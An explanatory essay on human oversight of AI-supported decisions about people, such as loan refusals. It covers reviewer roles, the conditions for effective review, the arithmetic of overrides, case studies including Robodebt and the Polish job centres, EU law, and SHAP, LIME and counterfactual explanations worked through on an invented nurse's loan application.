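# Explainability, Expert Validation and Human Oversight of AI Decisions That Affect People

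## AI-supported decisions and the people involved in them

In an AI-supported decision, a computer system supplies a score, ranking or recommendation about a person, and an organisation acts on it. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, welfare offices to check claims, employers to shortlist candidates, and police officers to estimate who will reoffend. Some systems learned their rules from past cases, while others follow rules that programmers wrote. Organisations often assign someone to review the output before or after it takes effect. This work is called human oversight, which means monitoring an AI system and intervening when its outputs or use threaten to cause harm.

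Human oversight is operational when people can and do correct wrong outputs, so that fewer harms result than would without them. It is nominal when an organisation assigns a reviewer but outcomes would be much the same without that person. De Cooman, in a commentary on a European judgment about credit scoring, uses the similar terms "nominal" and "effective" oversight. An organisation chart can look identical in both cases, so it helps to follow a single decision and ask who could have changed it at each step.

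### One loan application, from data to appeal

Take an invented lender that receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Its model recommends refusing 3,000 of them. Of these refusals 300 are wrong, in a narrow sense: a full reading of the file would show false data or a breach of the lender's own policy. Some of the other 2,700 applicants would no doubt have repaid, and a critic might find the policy too strict, but nobody could settle those disputes by reading a file. The 300 are errors that a person could find. The lender does not know which they are, or even that there are 300 of them. (The figures leave aside any wrong approvals among the remaining 7,000.)

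Suppose one of the 300 is a nurse whose credit record contains a default belonging to someone else with the same name. The lender first collects what she typed into the form, her bank statements, and her credit record, which it buys from a credit agency. The false default enters with that record, before the model runs.

The model turns the data into a score that estimates how likely the nurse is to repay. A software company built the model. The EU's AI Act calls that company the provider, meaning the one that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The lender is the deployer because it uses the system in its own decisions. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on the forms of human involvement, Baum and Laux (2026) recommend keeping these roles apart even where EU law does not apply. The distinction matters in a case like this one because the provider can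 change the model but usually knows nothing about the nurse, while the lender has her file but may know little about the model.

The lender chooses a threshold for the score, and any application that falls below it gets a recommendation to refuse. The threshold also determines how many refusals people have to review, which would be more than 3,000 if it were stricter.

The recommendation then goes to a reviewer, here a credit officer, who can confirm it or override it by deciding differently. To override correctly in this case, the officer would have to notice, for example, that the address on the defaulted loan was never the nurse's. If he confirms the recommendation, the lender sends the nurse, who is the affected person, a notice of refusal, perhaps with reasons. The notice is the first chance for someone who knows the default is not hers to spot the error, provided that it mentions the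 default. She can appeal by asking the lender to look again and sending it evidence. If the lender refuses again, she can complain to a regulator or go to court. The regulator does not make lending decisions itself and learns about the lender's system through complaints, inspections and paperwork, usually well after the event.

More than one company can be involved in a decision. The commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)* describes a German example in which the credit agency SCHUFA calculates a score and passes it to a third party such as a bank. The bank weighs the score with other factors and usually refuses credit when the score is low. Each company can then say that the other was responsible for part of the decision. According to Baum and Laux, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

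### Approving, supervising and auditing

The common phrase "human in the loop" covers so many arrangements that it conveys very little. Baum and Laux propose sorting these arrangements by cause and effect, and the simplest version of their test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. The person works as a gate if no output can take effect without them, and as a switch if the process runs by itself but they can stop or redirect it. Someone who reads the logs afterwards can correct the process but is too late to affect the decision they are reviewing.

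| Role | If the person does nothing | What the person can change | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | No refusal goes out | This applicant's outcome | An officer must confirm each of the 3,000 refusals |
| Supervisor | Refusals go out automatically | This applicant's outcome, with quick enough action | An officer watches the queue and can hold a refusal |
| Auditor | Refusals have already gone out | Later outcomes, through the model, the threshold or the instructions | A team reads a sample of last month's refusals |

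Someone whose signature is required is an approver, even if they sign mechanically. If the lender holds all refusals until a Friday review, the officer who can pull cases out that day is a supervisor, not an auditor, because the refusals have not yet taken effect, however long they have been held. An auditor who finds the nurse's file could ask the lender to reopen it, but that would be a new decision, made after the first had already done harm. Baum and Laux add a person who sets limits in advance, for instance with a rule that the model may never recommend refusal because of a default the applicant disputes. With such a rule in place, nobody needs to be watching when the nurse's application arrives.

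Engineers have long ranked ways of sharing decisions between people and computers on a scale of increasing automation, on which "the computer acts if the human approves" sits one step below "the human has a short time to veto". Baum and Laux rightly object that the two differ in kind. The difference matters in practice when the person responsible is overworked. If each decision needs that person's approval, a backlog builds up and managers notice. If the person can only veto decisions, refusals go out unchecked and nobody may notice.

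Baum and Laux question whether requiring a person's approval is the safest arrangement. They consider someone who has to click before the process can continue to be part of that process, whereas an overseer stands outside it, ready and able to step in. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU institutions' use of personal data, uses a broader definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), in which at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. An attentive approver meets that definition. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they also worry that the roles can conflict. A credit officer who must clear a queue of refusals has a reason to approve them quickly, yet is also responsible for making sure they aren't approved without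 proper review.

One solution is to divide oversight among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which an operator monitors single outputs, a subject expert reviews borderline cases, developers follow the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors communication between the front line and the developers. The paper groups this work into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. At the lender, the credit officer who spots the nurse's false default corrects one refusal out of 300. An analyst who notices that defaults are repeatedly assigned to the wrong person with the same name can have the record matching repaired, which may prevent a whole class of errors. The compliance officer makes sure that the lender meets its legal and contractual duties, and can insist on the repair. Each of these people needs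 time, information and authority to succeed.

### Automation bias, explanation and expert validation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The EDPS concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is equivalent to an automated one, even if the operator is formally responsible for the decision. Its example is HART, a tool that the police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to rate people's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS therefore advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it operated alone, and to oversee it effectively.

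The advice is sensible, but frequent agreement is weak evidence of bias, because reviewers should often agree with good recommendations. An officer at the lender who confirmed all 3,000 refusals without opening a file would be right 90 per cent of the time. That record would look respectable, but the officer would have corrected none of the 300 wrong refusals.

An explanation is an account of why a system produced its output. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (Biltgen, 2024) connects the need for explanations to the opacity of advanced systems, which leaves both their users and the people whose cases they decide with only "blind trust". Feature attribution, a common form of explanation, shows how much each input contributed to the output. It might show that the recorded default lowered the nurse's score more than any other input. A counterfactual explanation states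 what change in the inputs would have changed the output, for example that the model would have recommended approval without the default. Both explanations could be accurate about the model, and the officer still couldn't learn from them that the default belongs to another person, but he would at least know to check it.

In expert validation, people who know the subject of the decision test whether a system is fit for its stated use. The lender might ask experienced credit officers to read a few hundred old files in full, without seeing the model's output, and then compare their conclusions with the model's recommendations. Engineers can confirm that the model computes what its designers intended, but it may take someone who knows lending to notice that it treats parental leave as unemployment.

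### Why legislators asked for a person and an explanation

The best-known legal rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2016. This kind of rule predates modern AI. It goes back to a French law of the late 1970s and was already in the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2022).

In early 1974 the French press and public reacted strongly to SAFARI, a government project to link public files through a single identifier for each citizen. The Commission informatique et libertés (1975), which the government set up in response, looked for cases in which computers had already damaged anyone's liberty. It found few and was more worried about future harm. It was alarmed by computers' reputation for never making mistakes. A computer does not react to false data or a tendentious inference, yet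 its results would carry authority, and its users would generally have an interest in invoking that authority. One of the commission's examples was a business owner who fails to get credit because of a program he does not know and data he could not check. The commission wanted people to use computers to prepare decisions and then genuinely exercise their own judgement. It also wanted organisations to keep the data and the steps of the reasoning, so that the machine's "truth" could still be tested.

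The final text of the resulting law, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), already addressed much of what is debated today. Article 2 prohibited courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour even partly on an automated profile, and prohibited public bodies and private firms from basing one solely on such a profile. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) discusses the parliamentary report, whose author acknowledged that human decisions are fallible too but feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

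The European Commission took up the idea in 1990, for reasons Bygrave (2000) sets out in *Minding the machine*. The Commission was concerned that people lose any influence over a decision when an institution bases it solely on their "data shadow". In 1992 it also described what is now called automation bias. It wrote that a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

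Article 15 of the European Union (1995) directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing that evaluates such things as their creditworthiness. This rule did little to address the Commission's fear that people would defer to the machine, because a lender could apparently escape it by adding a person to the process. Bygrave responded by reading "solely" in a relative sense, so that a decision still counts as automated if nobody actively assesses the result before it becomes official. The directive also gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved", and Bygrave inferred that a lender must understand the logic and write it down before conveying it.

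Token human involvement remained a problem. In 2014 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and an adviser to the government, recommended confirming that human intervention must be real and not merely formal. A question in the Assemblée nationale put this proposal to the government. The same year, the European Parliament tried to extend the rule to decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and to require a human assessment and an explanation of the result. According to Djeffal, the compromise that became Article 22 of the GDPR kept only "solely". PANELFIT's *Right not to be subject to a decision* gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what the article covers. Where the GDPR permits automated decisions, under a contract or with consent, people can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome.

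Article 14 of the 2024 AI Act requires that people effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, those in the categories to which the Act attaches its main duties. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Baum and Laux contrast this with Article 22 of the GDPR, which, as worded, tests whether a human was present, while Article 14 tests whether the human was effective. Courts and regulators may apply either test differently from how it is worded.

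For the nurse and the other 299 applicants, much depends on three questions. Does review change outcomes, or do reviewers just sign off on the refusals? What can experts check before and while the lender uses the model? What does the law enforce when the lender falls short?

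## What makes human oversight work in practice

Whether a credit officer corrects the nurse's refusal depends partly on him and partly on what the lender lets him see and do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) covers both in a list of four conditions, which the EDPS and Gaube and colleagues have since built on. The conditions follow from the purpose of oversight, which Sterz and colleagues take to be reducing risk. People can reliably avert a harm only if some action available to them would avert it, they know that the harm is coming and what would stop it, they are in a fit state to act, and they want to avert it.

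### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Causal power means that the reviewer can change the system, its output or what follows from the output. How much power is enough varies. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while admissions staff who use a tool to assess university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the provider. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a decision that nobody in the workplace acts on, is not enough. If a manager at the lender reinstated every refusal that the credit officer had overridden, the officer would have no causal power despite having an override button.

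Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would lead to. To help the nurse, the officer needs to see the credit record behind the score, including the address on the defaulted loan. A clearer display of the score wouldn't help him, because the error is in the input. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the AI Act lists interpreting the output, but not the input, among the things overseers must be able to do.

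Self-control means that the reviewer can choose any available course of action and follow it through. People who are exhausted or drunk may lack it, and so may healthy, sober people whose minds wander because their work is uneventful. A reliable system makes such inattention more likely. It is rational to turn to other tasks when a machine rarely fails, and a long run without trouble can lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". At the lender, an officer who opens refusals at random will find nothing wrong in nine files out of ten.

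Reviewers have fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicting duties, like the credit officer's duties to clear the queue and to check it, are surely a more common problem. For example, a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview has a reason to leave an unfair ranking alone if the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

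One feature of a job can affect several conditions, sometimes in opposite directions. Time pressure limits what reviewers can find out, and if they have too little time to override a decision, it also removes their power to act. Having to justify decisions may make reviewers more attentive, but those who must file a report after every override and never after a confirmation may let a doubtful output stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies research on job design to the same four conditions, accepts that designers may be unable to stop a reviewer with bad intentions, but suggests that they can make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying.

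According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The paper warns against reading this definition into the law. An officer who had no time to open the nurse's file lacked epistemic access, so on this account he isn't morally responsible for her refusal, even though he confirmed it. Organisations may still blame him. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the system's reputation. Operators seem to sense the difference between being responsible and being blamed. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between their own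 actions and a drone crash.

### Judging oversight by its results

Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing, but the EDPS defines them separately. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions and is more than a formality. It calls oversight effective if that involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm, promoting fairness or making decisions more reliable. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Better lending decisions, for example, are also better outcomes for applicants. The most useful part of the definition of "meaningful" is its requirement that the person be "empowered and positioned" to monitor the system, which is a matter of causal power and epistemic access.

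The EDPS restates the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. This shifts the emphasis from the reviewer's state of mind to their standing in the organisation. Operators may hesitate to override the system because they fear the consequences, particularly if it later turns out to have been right, which is a realistic worry in a bank or a welfare office. But agency overlaps with the power to intervene, and the list no longer covers boredom or tiredness, although the document discusses attention elsewhere.

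The four conditions alone cannot establish that oversight works. Reviewers need "sufficient" knowledge, which means enough to achieve the purpose of the review. Sterz and colleagues reasonably defend this vagueness because the demands differ between settings, and they regard effectiveness as a matter of degree. But the lender can't tell from training certificates whether its officers know enough. It has to check whether they correct errors. If they don't, the four conditions can help it find out why.

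Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. Their framework separates a task layer, where people and an AI system do the work, from an oversight layer, where people watch that work and step in. Each layer has its own task, technology, people and organisation. The lender's task layer consists of the lending decisions, the model, the staff who use it and the lending policy. Its oversight layer has the task of reducing harm. That layer needs its own staff and working time, and perhaps its own software, such as an alert for a sudden rise in refusals.

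If the credit officer works in both layers, the lender must specify which of his hours, instructions and powers belong to oversight. Writing this down can expose problems. When Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would be lost between two designated overseers.

Within the oversight layer, people monitor the work, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then watch what happens. Monitoring can fail if the address on the nurse's supposed loan is in a database that the officer can't open. He might also miss it because it is on the fourth page of a report that he skims, or read it and assume that she has moved house. Access rights would solve only the first problem, and the others need a better display and better training. Intervention can fail too, if the officer lacks the authority or skill to act, or if no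 practical action would deal with the risk.

The framework describes three ways oversight can reduce harm, in order of difficulty: handover, error detection and synergy. In a handover, people take over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, a credit officer might assess an applicant whom the model cannot score because she has no credit history. The EDPS warns against assuming that handovers will happen. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may continue unless someone has built in a way to pass the case to a person. A handover would probably not help the nurse, because a recorded default is an ordinary input that need not make the model uncertain.

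Error detection can help because the reviewer finds wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy, in which the reviewer and the system together perform better than either would alone, also requires the reviewer to rely on the system when it is right.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Reviewers who override a system will sometimes be wrong, so it isn't enough to count the errors they correct. Suppose they check N outputs, of which a share e is wrong. They correct a share d of the wrong outputs, the detection rate, and wrongly change a share f of the correct ones, the false override rate. They therefore remove d × e × N errors and add f × (1 − e) × N new ones. Review leaves fewer errors than it found only if

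d × e > f × (1 − e).

At the lender N is 3,000 refusals and e is 10 per cent, which gives 300 wrong refusals and 2,700 correct ones. Here are the results for three groups of officers:

| Officers | d | f | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left | Refusals confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 2% | 180 | 54 | 174 | 92.2% |
| Passive | 2% | 0.2% | 6 | about 5 | about 299 | 99.6% |
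| Overconfident | 60% | 10% | 180 | 270 | 390 | 85% |

The passive officers provide only nominal oversight. The lender would make fewer errors without the overconfident officers, even though they find as many wrong refusals as the careful ones do. Correct refusals outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a modest false override rate, f, adds many errors. If officers detect 60 per cent of wrong refusals, they reduce total errors only when f is below 6.7 per cent.

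In other words, more than half of all overrides must be right. The careful officers are right in 180 of their 234 overrides (77 per cent), and the overconfident ones in 180 of 450 (40 per cent). A lender could estimate this share without knowing how many errors the officers had missed, by having experts read a sample of the overridden files in full.

Improving the model can make human review harmful, even if the reviewers work as well as before. Suppose the provider reduced the wrong refusals from 300 to 60 out of 3,000. The careful officers, who correct 60 per cent of wrong refusals and mistakenly overturn 2 per cent of correct ones, would correct 36 errors and add about 59, leaving 83. They would have far fewer errors to find and slightly more correct refusals to overturn by mistake. At these rates, review adds more errors than it removes once fewer than about 3.2 per cent of the refusals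 are wrong.

The lender could respond by sending its officers only the files most likely to contain an error. Suppose a filter picked out 600 refusals that included 200 of the original 300 wrong ones. The careful officers would correct 120 and add 8 errors, leaving 188 errors overall. That is nearly as good as the 174 that would remain if they read all 3,000 files. In one technique that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the decision goes through automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses. But nobody reads the files that the filter leaves out, and the nurse's could easily be one of them if the filter looks for cases in which the model is unsure.

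Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which people gather evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in. If the lender tells passive officers to override more often, they will step in on less evidence. They will catch more wrong refusals but also change more correct ones, so d and f will both rise. To raise d without raising f, officers need better evidence, such as the address on the loan.

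So far the calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a wrong refusal does k times as much harm as a wrong override, review reduces the total harm when

k × d × e > f × (1 − e).

The overconfident officers pass this test if a wrong refusal is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a wrong override. If it is twice as harmful, the total harm falls from 600 units to 510, although the number of errors rises from 300 to 390. The careful officers pass unless a wrong override is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a wrong refusal.

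The lender loses money on a bad loan, while the nurse bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal, so a lender that counts only its own losses could decide that even careful review isn't worth paying for. The EDPS recommends training operators on which kind of error to watch for, because a false fraud alert at a bank is much less serious than a missed breast cancer. Loan officers may need more than this training, since professionals in recruitment and lending tended to put their company's interests before fairness in a study that the EDPS cites.

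The condition compares review with no review, which is a lower standard than synergy. To show synergy, the lender would also have to count the errors its officers make when deciding the same applications without the model. Neither comparison includes the officers' wages.

Most organisations know none of these rates. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveys 41 policy documents from around the world and objects to policies that rely on oversight without evidence that people can do it. Green calls for institutions to obtain that evidence before requiring oversight. Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but answer that operators have sometimes caught a system's errors, and that it would be premature to give up on oversight before working out what makes it effective. Both positions are compatible with the arithmetic,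 because review can remove errors or add them, and an organisation can't tell which is happening unless it has measured its reviewers.

### How the conditions fail in real cases

In the summer of 2020, after the pandemic had prevented school exams, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results. About 40 per cent of the results were lower than teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. These experts lacked causal power, however much they knew. They needed power over the model itself, because nobody could have corrected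 so many grades one at a time. Public protest led Ofqual to drop the calculated grades within days of publishing the A-level results.

Staff at Polish job centres were formally allowed to override the profiles a scoring system gave unemployed people, but they rarely did. From 2014 to 2019 the system used 24 pieces of information to sort people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Early statistics in Jedrzej Niklas's *Poland*, an account of the system published by AlgorithmWatch, show that staff rejected just under 1 in 100 profiles. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, similarly reports that they accepted 99.4 per cent. Other research puts corrections at below 4 per cent.

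According to AlgorithmWatch, the staff mostly lacked time to consider each case and also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that they had little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The software also required staff to justify a decision only when they departed from its recommendation, a one-sided requirement that Sterz and colleagues warn about.

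Automation bias, the obvious explanation for such figures, fits the Polish case poorly. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it, and traced this partly to policy and the way the offices worked. *How context matters* (2025), a study of oversight in welfare offices, criticises earlier research more broadly for concentrating on people's cognitive limits. Many Polish staff already distrusted the computer, so training them to do so would have achieved little. They needed time and managers who would support their overrides.

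Doctors reviewing claims at the American health insurer Cigna seem to have lacked information about the patients, or the time to read it. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that they had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches. At that speed they could not have read the patients' medical files. Cigna disputes this picture and describes the program as a way to speed up routine payments. Patients brought a class action in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of it to go ahead. The judge decided whether the complaint was legally adequate, not whether its account of the reviews was true.

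The EDPS presents Robodebt, an Australian debt recovery scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, as a failure of intentions. The scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS considers that these employees had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the system, but that their aims were wrong for the job.

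That account is too simple. Managers set the targets, so the unfitting intentions were largely theirs, and it is doubtful how much power the staff had. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme considered, in its 2023 report, the removal of people from the process a key cause of the harm. Better intentions would not have been enough either, because an employee who carefully checked the arithmetic would still have confirmed false debts. The scheme often spread a year's income evenly over every fortnight, which made people with irregular work look as if they had under-reported their earnings.

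None of these cases is mainly about self-control. The clearest example in the EDPS document is from outside administrative work. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and they criticised Uber for relying on a system that did not keep her attentive. A bored credit officer is harder to identify because his confirmations look the same as an attentive officer's.

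### What an agreement rate can show

Spain's VioGén system, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, might be another example of inattention. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS says that such a high figure may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about how much the officers use their own judgement.

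The agreement rate does not show whether review reduces errors. Suppose 300 of the lender's 3,000 refusals were wrong, and its officers confirmed 95 per cent of the refusals and overrode the other 150. If all 150 were wrong refusals, errors would fall to 150. But if the officers picked files at random, about 15 of the 150 would be wrong refusals and 135 would be correct ones, so errors would rise to 420. A perfect reviewer would confirm 90 per cent, while the overconfident officers confirm only 85 per cent and make the results worse. A target for disagreement would encourage reviewers to override more decisions without ensuring that the overrides were correct.

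A reviewer's agreement rate limits how many errors they can have corrected, because each correction requires an override. At the Polish rate of 99.4 per cent, the lender's officers would override 18 of the 3,000 refusals, and so correct at most 18 of the 300 wrong ones. That would be strong evidence of nominal oversight. But if only 15 of the 3,000 refusals were wrong, officers with the same agreement rate could have caught every error. Interpreting the rate therefore requires knowing roughly how often the system is wrong.

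Nobody could tell how many wrong profiles staff had let through in the Polish system, because there was no standard for a correct one. The ministry had adjusted the scoring formula until the three profiles came out in proportions it had chosen in advance, and had made no statistical analysis of what unemployed people needed. The number of overrides also left out some of the ways staff intervened. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it, and that some chose which answers to enter based on the profile that would result. Such cases would count as agreement, although a person had changed the outcome.

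Reviewers can be doing their job even when they change nothing. Baum and Laux observe that an attentive reviewer who lets a sound decision pass doesn't affect that decision, but would have stopped a defective one. An inattentive reviewer would leave the same record for that case. Their records differ only when the system is wrong, which is why some organisations seed the reviewers' queue with cases whose correct answers they already know.

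## What an explanation of an AI output can and cannot show

An explanation of the model's output might give the lender's officers some of the evidence they need to correct wrong refusals. It can be a feature attribution, a counterfactual, a model simple enough to read, or a language model's account in words.

Suppose the lender's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and recommends refusal at 40 per cent or more. The lender compares the nurse with a baseline applicant, and to keep the arithmetic short, she differs from that applicant in only two ways. Her income is lower, and her credit record shows missed payments, which in fact belong to the other person with her name. The model gives these risks:

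| | No missed payments | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline income | 10% | 30% |
| The nurse's income | 20% | 60% |

### A model simple enough to read

If that table were the whole model, nobody would need a separate explanation, because an officer could find the nurse's cell and see how the other three differ from it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

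Some models are simple enough to read directly. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A short decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions in order. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) calls a model interpretable if someone with enough training can in principle understand it, and reports that financial institutions often prefer simple methods that their staff can work with. But in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that nobody can understand a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of inputs affect the result, even though every weight can be inspected.

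An officer cannot read a large neural network or a forest of hundreds of decision trees. For such models, engineers use post-hoc explanation, in which a second program feeds the model altered inputs and builds an explanation from the resulting outputs.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

The best-known form of feature attribution is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the gain in this example is the 50 percentage points between the baseline risk of 10 per cent and the nurse's 60 per cent.

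The calculation gives the baseline applicant the nurse's values one at a time. If her income comes first, the risk rises from 10 to 20 per cent, and her missed payments then raise it to 60, so income gets 10 points and the missed payments get 40. If the missed payments come first, they get 20 points (from 10 to 30) and income gets 30 (from 30 to 60). Averaging the two orders gives income 20 points and the missed payments 30, which add up to the full 50-point rise.

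With more inputs the same average runs over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is input i's share, and n is the number of inputs. The sum covers every set S of inputs that excludes i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's estimate when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. In the nurse's case, S is either empty or contains the one other input, and each possibility has a weight of one half.

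On their own, the nurse's income adds 10 points and the record adds 20. The remaining 20 points appear only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits them equally. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive division that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the model's output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input whose effect grows never gets a smaller share. These conditions are reasonable, but they don't make the equal split a fact about the nurse. The computation required also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so software usually estimates the values.

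LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one near a single applicant. The program makes variants of the application with some inputs switched off, which for the nurse means set to baseline. It runs the model on each variant and gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, using only a few inputs so that people can read it. Formally, it chooses the simple model g that minimises

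L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L measures how badly g matches the real model f near the applicant, π defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity. The explanation consists of the weights in g.

The nurse's application has only four variants, so LIME's result is easy to work out. If each switched-off input halves a variant's weight, LIME assigns about 23 points to income and 33 to the record. If each one cuts the weight to a tenth, the figures are 28 and 38. SHAP gave 20 and 30 for the same model and person. Lundberg and Lee trace such differences to LIME's settings, which users choose by rule of thumb and which do not in general reproduce the Shapley values.

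LIME's simple model also may not match the real one. With the first setting, it puts the nurse's risk at 58 per cent instead of 60. The gap is small here, but Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even for cases close to the applicant's. They suggest estimating the mismatch and showing it to the user, and a lender should probably do at least that.

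### Finding a change that would reverse the result

A program that produces counterfactual explanations looks for a small change in the inputs that moves the applicant across the threshold. In the nurse's case, restoring either of two inputs to its baseline value would reverse the refusal. Her risk would be 20 per cent without the missed payments and 30 per cent with the baseline income, both below the threshold of 40.

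The lender could therefore truthfully tell her either that she would have got the loan with a clean payment record or that she would have got it with a higher income. If it tells her only the second, she has no reason to look at her credit record and may spend two years trying to earn more. Even if the lender reports the smallest change that would have got her the loan, somebody has to decide how many euros of income count as much as one missed payment.

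Some changes are also beyond the applicant's control. In Górski's example, a person can't become younger but might be able to cancel some credit cards. Researchers use the term "recourse" for advice on changes the applicant could make. The nurse doesn't need recourse, since she has done nothing she could change.

### What the example leaves open

The figures give the officer a reason to check the missed payments, but not the news that they belong to someone else. They also leave open whether the lender may use these inputs in this way. Income might partly stand in for sex, for instance, if many of the low earners in the lender's data are women who work part time. The figure of 20 points would be the same whether a court considered that acceptable or not. Górski warns that apparently neutral data can bring race or gender into a score, and argues that applicants need a justification as well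 as an explanation. An explanation in this sense describes how the system reached its result, whereas a justification gives legal and social reasons why the result is acceptable. (What the law obliges a lender to tell applicants is a separate matter.)

The example also does not show whether the model is accurate for people like the nurse. Suppose that only 35 per cent of applicants with her income and a real record of missed payments default. The model's 60 per cent would then be too high, and the lender would be refusing a group that should pass its own threshold. SHAP would still divide the same 50 points into 20 and 30. To find the mistake, the lender would have to compare the model's estimates with actual default rates.

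### The baseline, and what attributions cannot reveal

The split into 20 and 30 points depends on which applicant the lender compares the nurse with. The model and the nurse stay the same throughout the following table.

| Baseline applicant | Baseline risk | Points for income | Points for missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline income, no missed payments | 10% | 20 | 30 |
| The nurse's income, no missed payments | 20% | 0 | 40 |
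| Baseline income, missed payments | 30% | 30 | 0 |

In the last row the false record gets no points, because the comparison applicant has missed payments too. An officer who saw only that result would probably look elsewhere for the error. SHAP software commonly averages over many people instead of using one comparison applicant, so the choice of those people affects the result in the same way.

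A correct attribution can also fail to show the applicant what would change the decision. A second model might estimate a risk of 10 per cent for the baseline applicant, 30 per cent with the nurse's income alone, 40 per cent with the missed payments alone, and 60 per cent with both. Its Shapley values are again 20 for income and 30 for missed payments. But raising her income to the baseline would leave her risk at 40 per cent, and the lender would still refuse her. The two models give the same prediction and attribution, yet that rise in income would get her the loan only under the first.

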